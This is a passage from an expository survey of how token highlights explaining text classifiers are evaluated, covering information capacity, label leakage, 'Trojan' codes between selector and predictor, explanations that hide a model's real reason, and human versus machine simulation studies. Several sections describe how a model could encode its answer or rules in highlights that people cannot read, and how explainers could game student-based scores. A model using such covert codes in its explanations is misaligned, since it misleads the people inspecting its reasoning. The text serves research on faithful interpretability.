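How well the limit blocks the weights is a matter of arithmetic. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message chosen from N possibilities can carry at most log₂ N bits. If the teacher must mark exactly 20 tokens in a 200-token review, the number of possible highlights is

C(200, 20) = 200! / (20! × 180!) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷

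and log₂ of that is about 90 bits. A thousand highlighted reviews can therefore carry about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

At 32 bits each, BERT-base's 110 million weights take up 440 megabytes, about 39,000 times as much as a thousand highlighted reviews can carry. Sending the weights through highlights would therefore take about 39 million reviews. No student in the sentiment experiments received more than 8,000. Even at 4 bits each, the weights would be almost 5,000 times too big for a thousand highlighted reviews.

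The capacity depends heavily on the format. For a 200-token review with ten sentences, the upper limits are:

| What the teacher may send | Bits per review | Per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit score for every token | 6,400 | 800 kB |
| Any 80 tokens (40%) | 190 | 24 kB |
| Any 20 tokens (10%) | 90 | 11 kB |
| Any 10 tokens (5%) | 54 | 7 kB |
| One span of 20 tokens | 7.5 | 0.9 kB |
| One whole sentence | 3.3 | 0.4 kB |

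Requiring a highlight to be a single span makes it easier to read and reduces the information it can carry. In a 200-token text, a 20-token span can start in only 181 places, so it can carry a twelfth as many bits as 20 tokens highlighted anywhere in the text.

These figures are upper limits, and a real highlight tells the student less about the teacher. Anyone could guess that a sentiment classifier responds to "poorly acted", so marking those words adds little. Two methods with the same limit can also convey different amounts of information. A random highlight has the same 90-bit limit as one based on attention, but contains no information about the teacher.

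The limit stops a teacher from sending a large network, but the teacher could still send a small model. The five-term score in the previous section has six numbers, which take 192 bits and would fit into three highlights. A teacher could also send a list of words that indicate sentiment. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so 15 bits can identify one and a 16th can indicate whether it counts for or against the film. A thousand highlights could then list more than 5,600 tokens with their directions, enough for a simple sentiment classifier. A student that knew the code could use the list, but a person would see only scattered marks. The format rule would allow such a message, although the students in the experiments couldn't decode it because their training treats each mark as a sign that a token is important.

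Limiting how much text the teacher can highlight also cannot stop it from passing on its answer. A positive or negative label takes one bit, and a 10% highlight has room for 90 bits. The teacher could mark words in the first half of every positive review and in the second half of every negative one. Even a highlight limited to a single sentence leaves more than enough room for this. Only a limit of zero bits would rule it out by capacity alone, and the teacher would then have only one possible highlight for each review.

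## Highlights that give away the answer

A teacher could reveal its label with a very simple code, marking the first 10% of the tokens in every review it labels positive and the next 10% in every review it labels negative. In a 200-token review, it would mark either tokens 1 to 20 or tokens 21 to 40, and the format permits both. A student that knows the code can read the label from the position of the marks, but it learns nothing about what in the review led the teacher to that label.

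Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the teacher's answer without showing what led to it. Pruthi and colleagues include such highlights in their experiments as "trivial" explanations, to check that these don't score well on their own measure. They can get full marks on measures where the student sees the explanation during the test.

### Codes that training can produce

Nobody would seriously propose this code as an explanation, but some systems can learn a similar one by themselves. In Lei and colleagues' system, one network (the selector) marks words and another (the predictor) receives only those words. Researchers often call the highlights faithful because the unmarked words cannot have affected the predictor. But the selector processes the whole text, so it can predict the label first and then encode it in its choice of words to highlight.

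In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), Zheng, Booth and colleagues describe how to build such a system deliberately. They start with an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. A selector marks the first word if that classifier's answer is positive, and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier then learns to reproduce the answer from the marked words, which only requires counting them. The system should be as accurate as the original classifier, but its highlights are no easier to interpret than that classifier.

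A penalty on long highlights can encourage such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves this for a selector and predictor trained together, assuming the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are categories. Under these assumptions, the best strategy is to mark at most one feature. In a 200-token text, the position of a single marked token can identify any of 200 categories, whatever the word is.

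In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three forms. The shape of the highlight, such as its position or length, may encode the label. An arbitrary choice of tokens may also encode it, with commas standing for one category and full stops for another. Or the selector may highlight telling words for every category but one, so that the predictor chooses the remaining category by default. This default is sensible for film reviews, since a review with no complaints may well be positive, but the reader of that review sees highlights on words that had no particular bearing on the label.

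### Deciding first and choosing the words afterwards

A highlight can mislead even when it doesn't encode the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a short review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system wrongly labels it negative, mainly because "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data than "disappointed" is. If the film were about Hawaii, the label would be positive. But the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so it chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed".

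The selector marks "disappointed" only after it has computed a negative label, so the predictor can infer that label from the word as reliably as from "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. A reader of the highlight will conclude that the system misunderstood a mild complaint, and will have no reason to suspect a prejudice about Iran.

Zheng and colleagues make their own example harder to detect in the same way. The selector now marks the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on what the full-text classifier has already decided, instead of the first word or two. A single network can then learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together, so there is no separate decision step for an inspector to find.

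They conclude that people can't rely on a highlight unless they understand how the system selects it, and their experiments suggest that people don't understand this. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "slice" for "piece". When the predicted label stayed the same, the highlight still changed in 34% of cases for one system and 23% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what they would get by guessing.

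### What readers assume

A highlight on "disappointed" misleads even though the predictor saw only that word. Jacovi and Goldberg explain this with an idea from social psychology. When people explain behaviour, they describe what caused it, but they also attribute intentions, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". Jacovi and Goldberg call this second part social attribution, and argue that readers do the same with highlights by assuming that something chose the words for a purpose.

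Readers could reasonably take a highlight as either a summary or evidence. For a summary, the selector picks the most useful parts of the text before any decision is made, and the decision then rests on those parts. For evidence, the decision comes first, possibly from the whole text, and the marked words support it. Systems like Lei and colleagues' guarantee neither. Their selector may work out the answer before choosing the words, so the highlight may not be a proper summary. Their predictor is supposed to decide from the marked words, so the highlight isn't evidence for an earlier decision either.

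The difference matters to anyone who wants to challenge a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two imaginary systems that both label a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", while the other highlights a longer selection that reads like a summary. Suppose someone claims that the product's sturdiness had no effect on the label. The highlight on "nice" can't confirm or refute this claim, because the selector may have used the remarks about sturdiness to choose that word. The longer highlight seems to settle the question, but only if the selector was actually summarising the review.

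Jacovi and Goldberg try to ensure that the highlighted words really are evidence for the answer. A predictor first answers from the full text, and a selector then picks words from it. The predictor reads those words alone, and the system accepts the highlight only if the answer stays the same. This prevents the selector from passing the answer to the predictor in a private code, as long as the two have never trained together. Zheng and colleagues object that texts with missing words are unlike normal input and may produce arbitrary answers, although Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by also training their predictor on randomly highlighted texts. Zheng and colleagues would prefer a selector that people can understand and that picks words before the predictor answers.

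The remedy also doesn't uncover the real reason in the Iran example. A predictor that reads only "disappointed" will probably still answer "negative", so the highlight passes the check. In that case the word does support the label, but the reader still doesn't find out about "Iran".

### Evidence from trained systems

Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for codes in systems that researchers were using at the time. They trained a separate network to predict each system's decision from the mask alone, the list of zeros and ones without the words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the network was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system. It was right 54.2% of the time for Jain and colleagues' system, whose selector and predictor are trained separately and so have less opportunity to develop a code. Separate training did not help on reports of clinical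 trials, where the network predicted the decisions of Jain and colleagues' system more accurately (38.9%) than those of Lei and colleagues' (33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing).

Another test used only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. These measures predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' system on IMDB 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same measures taken from the full reviews.

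Jacovi and Goldberg say such results don't prove that the predictor used these signals, only that we can't rule it out. Highlights that simply mark the relevant evidence could also differ in shape between categories. For example, if negative film reviews tend to open with the verdict and positive ones tend to end with it, the highlights will fall in different places.

More recent work has observed such codes directly. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, trained networks to mark one sentence in a beer or hotel review and classify the review from that sentence. In most cases, the networks eventually learned to mark the first sentence for one category and a later sentence for the other.

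Plyler and Chi responded by saving versions of each network during training and rejecting any whose highlights fell in clearly different places for the two categories. They divided each review into tenths and allowed a difference of at most 20% in any tenth. This test catches codes based on position, but would miss a code that used commas and full stops. It could also reject a network that uses no code, if verdicts really do appear in different places in the two categories of review.

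Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found a punctuation code of this kind. In one example, a system correctly labels a review positive about a beer's appearance but highlights only a full stop. To see how easily a predictor picks up such signals, they had a selector mark a random 10% of each review and trained a predictor on the results. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same snippets, so the snippets contained little sentiment and the predictor must have used something else in them. Some of that was probably memorisation rather than a code that works in general, because the predictor did much worse on new reviews.

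The defence adds an attacker to the training. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker picks a full stop from a negative review, which also produces the answer "positive". The predictor then learns to give equal probability to both answers for whatever the attacker picks. After this training, the attack succeeded only about half the time, which is close to chance.

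The highlights also overlapped more with human ones. For the appearance of beer, with 10% of the text marked, their F1 score rose from 48.8 to 57.8. F1 combines the share of the system's marked words that people also marked with the share of human-marked words that the system found. But overlap with human highlights measures plausibility, and the highlight on "disappointed" would also score well.

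Newer language models haven't removed the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes both uninformative codes and meaningless selections as continuing problems in systems built on them. Lei and colleagues' method scored an F1 of only 20.0 on the same beer task when it used BERT in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### Restricting the messages and the listener

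Researchers who score explanations have tried to keep leakage from inflating their results. The problem was especially serious for Treviso and Martins because they trained an explainer and a layperson model together. A private code between the two would maximise the communication success rate, because the layperson could always recover the classifier's decision from it.

Treviso and Martins took several precautions to keep the explainer from giving away the answer. The explainer could not use any of 127 stopwords (common words such as "the"). The layperson was a simple linear model that received the words in no particular order, so the explainer could not use a code based on word position. The trivial highlights at the start of this section would therefore work poorly with this layperson, although Pruthi and colleagues say such highlights would earn a perfect score. By the end of training,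 the explainer received the classifier's decision only 20% of the time. Training also rewarded it for reproducing the classifier's internal numbers.

Pruthi and colleagues object that these restrictions probably solve only part of the problem. An explainer could still send a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Neither is a stopword, and a linear model can learn to tell them apart.

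Treviso and Martins looked for such codes by measuring the entropy of the explainer's vocabulary, a measure of how varied its words are. If an explainer always uses the same few words, it may be relying on a code. On IMDB reviews, they found:

| How often the explainer sees the decision | Communication success | Entropy | Equally common words that would give this entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.0% | 6.16 | about 70 |
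| 20% of the time | 98.5% | 6.05 | about 66 |
| 50% of the time | 99.7% | 5.63 | about 50 |
| Always | 99.9% | 3.72 | about 13 |

The last column assumes the entropy is in bits. For comparison, marking the words with the highest attention weights gave an entropy of 9.38, equivalent to about 670 equally common words. When the explainer was always given the decision, its highlights conveyed that decision almost perfectly with a tiny vocabulary.

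Treviso and Martins chose the 20% setting and tested it on people. For IMDB, people recovered the classifier's decision from the messages 96.75% of the time, almost as often as the machine layperson. The messages averaged fewer than three words, but long film reviews contain many words like "good" and "bad" that reveal the label to anyone.

The other task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The machine layperson succeeded 93.5% of the time, but people succeeded only 58%, less than with any other explainer in the study. The entropy for this task was quite normal, at 9.81, so the variety of the words did not reveal that the explainer's messages worked for its partner but not for people.

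### Adjusting the score for leakage

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) try to correct the score afterwards instead of restricting the explanations. They developed the method for written explanations, but it could apply to highlights too. Their student sees both the input and the explanation during the test. They count an explanation as leaking if the student can predict the teacher's answer from it alone.

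This is a broader definition than revealing the answer through a code. "Poorly acted" leaks too, because anyone who sees these words will guess that the label is negative. Hase and colleagues accept that good explanations often leak, and estimate that explanations written by people do so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They therefore don't throw leaking explanations away. They compute the gain from explanations separately for the leaking and non-leaking cases and take the plain average:

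LAS = ½ × (gain in leaking cases + gain in non-leaking cases)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. In those cases, explanations raise the student's accuracy from 80% to 100%, a gain of 0.20. In the other 100, they raise it from 60% to 65%, a gain of 0.05. The overall gain is 0.185, mostly because of leakage. The adjusted score is 0.125 because it weights the two groups equally.

Pruthi and colleagues point out that this adjusted score fails when a teacher uses a code consistently. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, that one example determines half the score. For instance, if the code raises the student's accuracy from 50% to 100%, the gain in the leaking group is 0.50. The gain for the remaining example can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the adjusted score is −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75, and a useless code could score very well.

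The method also depends on detecting leaks correctly. Hase and colleagues used a language model for this, and three of the researchers checked its work by hand on 600 cases. The model had classed 214 explanations as non-leaking, but the human judges could work out the answer from 87 of them. Researchers still use such detectors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which scores how much a model's written reasoning helps another model, removes cases where a detector finds the answer in the text. For mathematics, the detector searches for phrases such as "the answer is", so it would miss an answer given in a hidden code.

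### Withholding explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues don't need to detect leaks, because their student models get highlights only during training, when they already have the labels. A highlight that encodes a label therefore gives them no new information.

They used trivial highlights to check whether this works. The table shows the simulation accuracy (%) of students that learned from different kinds of highlights. "Best" is the attribution method with the highest score in that row.

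| Student and number of labelled reviews | None | Trivial | Random | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1,000 | 91.5 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| BERT-base, 2,000 | 92.6 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| BERT-base, 4,000 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| BiLSTM, 4,000 | 71.1 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| BiLSTM, 8,000 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 88.3 |

With 1,000 examples, the trivial highlights lowered BERT-base's accuracy by almost nine points. The training method for the students in the first two rows pushes their attention towards the marked tokens, so the trivial highlights taught them to concentrate on the opening of each review. The students in the other rows learned to predict the marks as well as the labels. For trivial highlights, that amounts to predicting the label twice, so it should have little effect.

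The BiLSTM with 4,000 examples doesn't fit this pattern, because trivial highlights raised its accuracy by 6.3 points. Pruthi and colleagues don't mark the difference as statistically significant, and they conclude that trivial highlights do not outperform having none. But random highlights added 4.7 points in the same setting, and the best method added 8.4. Much of this student's gain seems to have come from learning a second task, whatever the highlights were. A fairer measure of the best method's highlights would be their 3.7-point gain over random ones.

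Withholding explanations is the strongest of these defences against codes for the label, but it works less well against a dominant selector. A student that learns from highlights on "disappointed" will learn to associate that word with a negative label. It will be wrong about cheerful reviews of films set in Iran, and its score will fall if the test contains enough of them. If there are only a few, the highlights may still raise the score, since reviews containing "disappointed" usually are negative.

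### Codes for the teacher's rules

A label coded into the highlights doesn't help the student during the test, when the highlights are gone. But the highlights could also encode how the teacher decides, for example through a list of words that indicate sentiment. A student that decoded the list during training could still use it during the test, and its simulation accuracy would rise.

The students in the sentiment experiments couldn't decode such a list, but that protection is weaker if an explainer and a student train together. Pruthi and colleagues suggest training explainers on feedback from students, and Fernandes and colleagues later trained them this way.

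Such a code could be very hard to detect. Suppose that in each review two tokens are almost tied for the last place in the highlight. The teacher can choose either without making the highlight look odd, and each choice sends one bit. A thousand reviews carry 1,000 bits, enough for 62 words with their directions, at 16 bits per word, or for five copies of the six numbers in the earlier five-term score. Nearly all the marks would still be on the most important tokens, so tests that remove the highlighted words would give almost the same results.

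It is less clear that ordinary training would find this code. The codes that Plyler and Chi observed were crude, and they helped immediately because each highlight gave away the label of its own review. A word list helps only after the student has combined many highlights, so training gets a much weaker signal.

An explainer might more easily learn to exploit how its student learns. If the student pays attention to whatever is marked, the explainer can mark the words that best correct the student's mistakes, whether or not the teacher relied on them. The student would get better at predicting the teacher, and the explainer would break no rule about the format or the test, but the highlights would no longer describe what influenced the teacher.

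One way to check for both problems is to give the highlights to students that took no part in the training, preferably ones with a different architecture and way of learning. A private code would be useless to them, and highlights chosen to suit another student's habits would probably help them less. These students can include people, who are the readers the format restriction is meant to serve.

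## What machine and human students learn from highlights

A machine student can use highlights only if its training procedure turns them into a learning signal. Pruthi and colleagues tried two such procedures.

### Two ways to learn from marks

Attention regularisation pushes the student to attend to the words in the teacher's highlight. It works only on students that have attention weights. The researchers turn each highlight into a target that divides attention equally among the marked tokens and leaves almost none for the others. Training then minimises

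loss = label loss + λ × KL(target ‖ student's attention)

The label loss is high when the student predicts the teacher's labels badly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's attention is from the target and is zero when the two match. The constant λ sets how much weight the highlights get. In a 200-token review with 20 marked tokens, the target gives each marked token 5% of the attention. A student that spreads its attention evenly over the review gives each of them 0.5%, so the divergence is ln(0.05/0.005), or about 2.3. If the student instead spreads half of its attention evenly over the marked tokens, the divergence falls to about 0.7.

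Multitask learning gives the student a second job. It has to predict which tokens the highlight marks, as well as the label:

loss = −log p(label | review) − log p(highlight | review)

The student uses most of its network for both finding highlights and predicting the label. Learning to find "poorly acted" requires it to tell a verdict from a plot summary, which may also help it predict the label. The procedure also works for students without attention weights, such as the plain BiLSTM.

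Pruthi and colleagues first tried both procedures with people as the teachers, using film reviews with human labels and highlights. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised the accuracy of the student, BERT-base, at predicting the human labels from 75.5% to 81.5%, slightly above the 81.1% it reached with 1,200 reviews and no highlights. Multitask learning did not help at 600 reviews but added 1.4 points at 1,200. The student's accuracy also fell as the researchers randomly erased more of the human highlights (the correlation was −0.72). So a student can learn from good highlights with either procedure, given enough examples.

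### Highlights from a BERT teacher

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT-base classifier. The table shows how often a BERT-base student matched the teacher after attention regularisation on 2,000 reviews with 10% of the tokens marked. It also shows the same methods' scores on DeYoung and colleagues' two tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A good highlight scores high on the first and low on the second.

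| Source of highlights | Simulation accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.2% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 92.6% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Random choice | 92.4% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 92.2% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
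| No highlights | 92.6% | – | – |

The student learned more from 2,000 reviews with attention highlights than from 8,000 reviews without highlights. With the 8,000, it reached 94.9%. LIME's highlights added nothing in this setting, and in the others they never raised a BERT-base student's score by more than 0.4 points.

The training procedure doesn't fully explain why attention highlights helped students most. Attention regularisation trains the student to attend to certain words, and attention highlights record where the teacher attended, so the two might work well together even if the highlights were poor explanations. But attention highlights also helped BERT students most under multitask learning, and the plain BiLSTM, which has no attention weights, did best with them at 8,000 reviews. At 4,000 reviews, the BiLSTM did better with layer conductance (79.5%) and integrated gradients (78.8%)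 than with attention (78.1%), so attention's clear lead may depend on the student being built much like the teacher.

### Whether students and tests agree

If the ranking of methods depended heavily on the student, the scores would reflect the students more than the highlights. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Across all 21 combinations of student and training procedure, the average was 0.52, so two rankings agreed on about three pairs in four on average. The lowest value was 0.28, between BERT-large and the plain BiLSTM. Changing settings such as the size or learning rate of one kind of student hardly changed the rankings, with an average τ of 0.95.

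The rankings from students agreed less with those from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with an average τ of 0.39. LIME came first on both tests. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME fitting its simple model to the teacher's outputs on texts with words missing, which both tests also use. DeepLIFT's highlights, by contrast, were worse than random ones on sufficiency but raised the student's accuracy by 0.8 points.

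LIME's result is hard to reconcile with a single measure of quality. Its highlights apparently mark words whose removal changes the teacher's output, yet they taught the student nothing, possibly because a word can be decisive in one review and of little use for predicting the next. A student benefits most from highlights that draw its attention to patterns that recur across reviews.

### Training the explainer to teach

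The score can rank explanations, so it can also serve as a training target. Fernandes and colleagues trained an explainer by adjusting only the weights it gave to the teacher's attention heads. A head is one of several attention calculations that a model runs in parallel, and their film-review teacher, a small model called ELECTRA, had 48. The student first takes a training step towards matching the teacher's labels and the explainer's importance scores. The procedure then calculates how a small change in each head's weight would have altered the student's errors on other reviews, which come without explanations, and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. These two steps repeat throughout training.

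With 500 reviews, students matched the teacher 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best of five ordinary methods, and 91.5% with the trained explainer. With 2,000 reviews, the trained explainer's advantage was much smaller. Students reached 92.8% with it and 91.5% with attention from the last layer alone.

These students received importance scores for every token, so the figures don't apply directly to 10% highlights. They also trained alongside the explainer, and a student trained separately might gain less. But 48 weights shared across all reviews leave very little room for a private code between explainer and student, so the students probably learned something about where the teacher attends.

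The ranking of the ordinary methods varied by task, so a method that teaches well on one task may be useless or harmful on another. Integrated gradients came second in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, but here it slightly lowered accuracy on film reviews when students had 2,000 examples. The gradient norm had done little for the earlier BERT-base students, but in a task that predicts the quality of machine translations, it raised the correlation between student and teacher from 0.77 to 0.85. Integrated gradients lowered that correlation to 0.71.

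Fernandes and colleagues also involved people, but not as students. Three volunteers ranked explanations of image classifications by how closely they resembled how the volunteers would explain a similar decision, and they ranked the trained explainer first. On film reviews, the trained explainer's scores also matched human highlights better than the ordinary methods' scores did. Both results concern plausibility. Nobody tested whether seeing the explanations helped a person predict the classifier's output.

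### When human highlights fail to help

The gain from human highlights on film reviews doesn't extend to every task. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested attention regularisation on 14 versions of six datasets, using four language models of similar size. The models learned from correct labels instead of a teacher's, so the experiment shows whether highlights help a model learn a task. Depending on the model, highlights raised the average score on 6 to 8 of the 14 versions. When Kamp and colleagues allowed for variation between training runs, only about 10 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version improved consistently, and half of those involved BERT.

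The largest reported benefit came when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data. Highlights improved its score by 14% on these topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. They may steer the model away from vocabulary specific to one topic, which would explain the difference. But the other three models showed no reliable improvement from highlights on the new topics.

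Sufficiency was a poor guide to how much highlights helped, although Kamp and colleagues had expected highlights to help most where they were most sufficient. For BERT, the correlation across datasets was in the expected direction but not significant, and for the other models it was weak or absent. Like LIME's result, this suggests that what a model can learn from a highlight is largely separate from how its output changes when the other words are removed.

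A model can also learn to produce highlights without making better predictions. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention head in BERT to match the words that people had marked in hateful or offensive posts. The model scored 0.54 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with human highlights, while an earlier BERT trained on the same kind of marks scored 0.12. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 69.6% and 69.8%. Deleting the marked words affected the new model's confidence no more than the older one's, so there is little sign that its decisions relied more on those words.

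### People as students

Pruthi and colleagues repeated their test with 30 crowdworkers in three groups. Each person saw 40 film reviews with the teacher's labels and with highlights chosen by attention, by LIME or at random. They then predicted the teacher's labels for 20 more reviews without highlights. The teacher had mislabelled half of the reviews, so someone who judged every review correctly would score 50%.

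The group with random highlights scored 75%, the attention group 69% and the LIME group 68%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The method that had helped machines most did no better with people than the one that had barely helped machines, and neither beat random highlights.

Hase and Bansal had already reached a similar result with 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. On short film-review extracts, LIME changed their accuracy by +1.0 point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. None of the other four kinds of explanation had a clear effect on text either. LIME did help with tabular data, raising accuracy by 11 points when the model predicted income from personal details. A table has the same few columns every time, so students can use an importance score for education in one case to help them judge the next, whereas a film review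 may contain hardly any of the words marked in the previous one.

One of their test items shows how a reader can study an explanation and still mispredict the model. The model had labelled the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its label for a version that changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The label flipped to negative, although LIME had given the three original words such small weights that replacing them seemed unlikely to matter. Across explanation types, only 7 of the 13 answers people gave after seeing explanations were right.

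The participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Their ratings didn't predict whether they would answer correctly, so asking people which highlights they find helpful can't replace testing whether the highlights help them.

### Small samples, few examples and no chance to ask

These results have drawn three replies. One is that the studies were too small, but whether they were depends on how much benefit we expect. The best highlights raised the BERT-base student's accuracy by 2.6 points. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups of people who score around 70%, a study would need nearly 5,000 predictions per group, or about 240 people predicting 20 reviews each. Pruthi and colleagues had about ten people per group.

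But those 2.6 points were 35% of the student's errors. If highlights also removed 35% of people's errors, their accuracy would rise from 70% to about 80%, and 13 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. Both figures treat every prediction as independent, so the study would actually need somewhat more people. The crowdworker study therefore couldn't have found a small benefit, but it had a fair chance of finding a large one.

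Another likely reason for the difference is that people saw too few examples. Machine students learned from hundreds or thousands of reviews, while Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. But explanations for people have to work within these limits, since few people will study hundreds of highlighted reviews to understand one classifier. If highlights only become useful at that scale, they will mainly help machines.

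The third reply comes from Pruthi and colleagues themselves, who suspected that people need to try out their guesses on the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 participants do this with classifiers that tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People can tell them apart only about 60% of the time, so participants could not rely on judging the reviews themselves. They guessed the classifier's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text and push the classifier towards the opposite label, with its confidence updating as they typed. In the training rounds they also saw highlights, which updated too. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember. On average, each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

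Highlights still didn't help people predict the model. For the BERT classifier, people's accuracy was 57.1% without highlights, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. The study was precise enough to rule out a large benefit. The estimated effect of LIME was between −5.5 and +5.4 points, while removing 35% of the errors would have added 15 points. Even for a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, colouring the words by their true weights made no clear difference to how well people predicted its output.

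Participants paid attention to the highlights. With LIME, more than half of their first edits fell on the top 20% of highlighted words. Integrated gradients raised the share of reviews they managed to flip from 15% to 24% while the highlights were on screen, but this advantage disappeared in the test rounds, when the highlights were removed. Participants had used the highlights to edit the current review and had learned little they could apply to the next one.

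Showing people a list of influential words alongside highlights did have a lasting benefit. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weighting model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 further hotel reviews, then listed the 20 words that counted most towards each label. Participants who saw this list during training, together with highlights based on the simple model's weights, flipped BERT's label on 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people who saw no explanations. Those who saw the simple model's highlights without the list flipped 21%, which was not significantly better than seeing no explanations. The list didn't help people predict BERT's labels, perhaps because weighing up a whole review takes more knowledge than finding a few words that will change the label.

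### Reading highlights while making a decision

All these tests remove the highlights before the final questions, but many readers would see them while making a decision. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied that situation with 1,626 people. In two of their three tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with advice from a classifier that was right 84% of the time. Some saw only the advice and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw highlights of the words that LIME rated most influential.

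On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% with a classifier's advice and its confidence figure, and 88% when highlights were added. The highlights made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. With highlights, people accepted more of the bad advice instead of catching the classifier's mistakes, presumably because a few well-chosen words make almost any verdict look reasonable.

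The pattern was different for book reviews, where highlights improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned to trust it less. They also tried highlights that a researcher had picked by hand, in case LIME's were too poor to be useful, but these brought no significant improvement. (The third task, law-school admission questions, used written explanations.)

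Schuff and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why people get so little from highlights. In their first study, people rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than the colours indicated, as if they were rating what mattered to them. One participant gave a full stop coloured red only 3 out of 7 because they saw no reason why it would be important. Highlights ought to reveal when a classifier relies on punctuation, but this participant discounted the evidence.

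Colour still influenced the ratings far more than anything else did, and the bias towards emotional words didn't recur when Schuff and colleagues used real scores from integrated gradients. The distortion from word length recurred there and in a German study, but replacing the colours with small bar charts removed it. Better design can therefore help people read a highlight correctly, but they still have to work out what it implies about other reviews.

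### Machine students as stand-ins for people

The case for machine students would be much stronger if their results predicted people's. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, compared the two directly. They trained small models to answer the same questions as human participants from the same information, including the explanations. In one task, the question was whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased:

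| Explanation | Machine accuracy (1,000 examples) | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP (a Shapley method) | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

Machines and people both did far better with LIME than with anything else. Machines scored much higher than people, though, and gained slightly from SHAP, which did not help people. In a second task, detecting a fault in a model's training data, the explanations that helped machines most were again the ones that helped people.

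Chen and colleagues also compared their machines with Hase and Bansal's participants on the income data, and LIME did best for both. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the machines had the explanation during the test, and a LIME explanation can reveal the model's output. People in Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test did not have the explanation at that stage.

None of these tasks used highlighted text. Even so, Chen and colleagues recommend simulated students only for choosing which explanations to test with people. They warn that a machine's accuracy doesn't measure how useful an explanation is to a person, and that small differences between explanations may not carry over to people. Most of the differences in Pruthi and colleagues' comparison are small. For the BERT-base student with 2,000 reviews, the first-ranked explanation leads the second by 1.6 points, and the second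 leads the fourth by only 0.2.

The machine results show that some highlights contain information about the teacher and that a learner with enough examples can extract it, but not that the intended readers can. Restricting explanations to forms people understand was supposed to guarantee that they could, but in a highlight, people understand the marked words, which is not the same as understanding the teacher. In the studies where people had to predict a text classifier's decisions, no kind of highlight clearly improved their accuracy.

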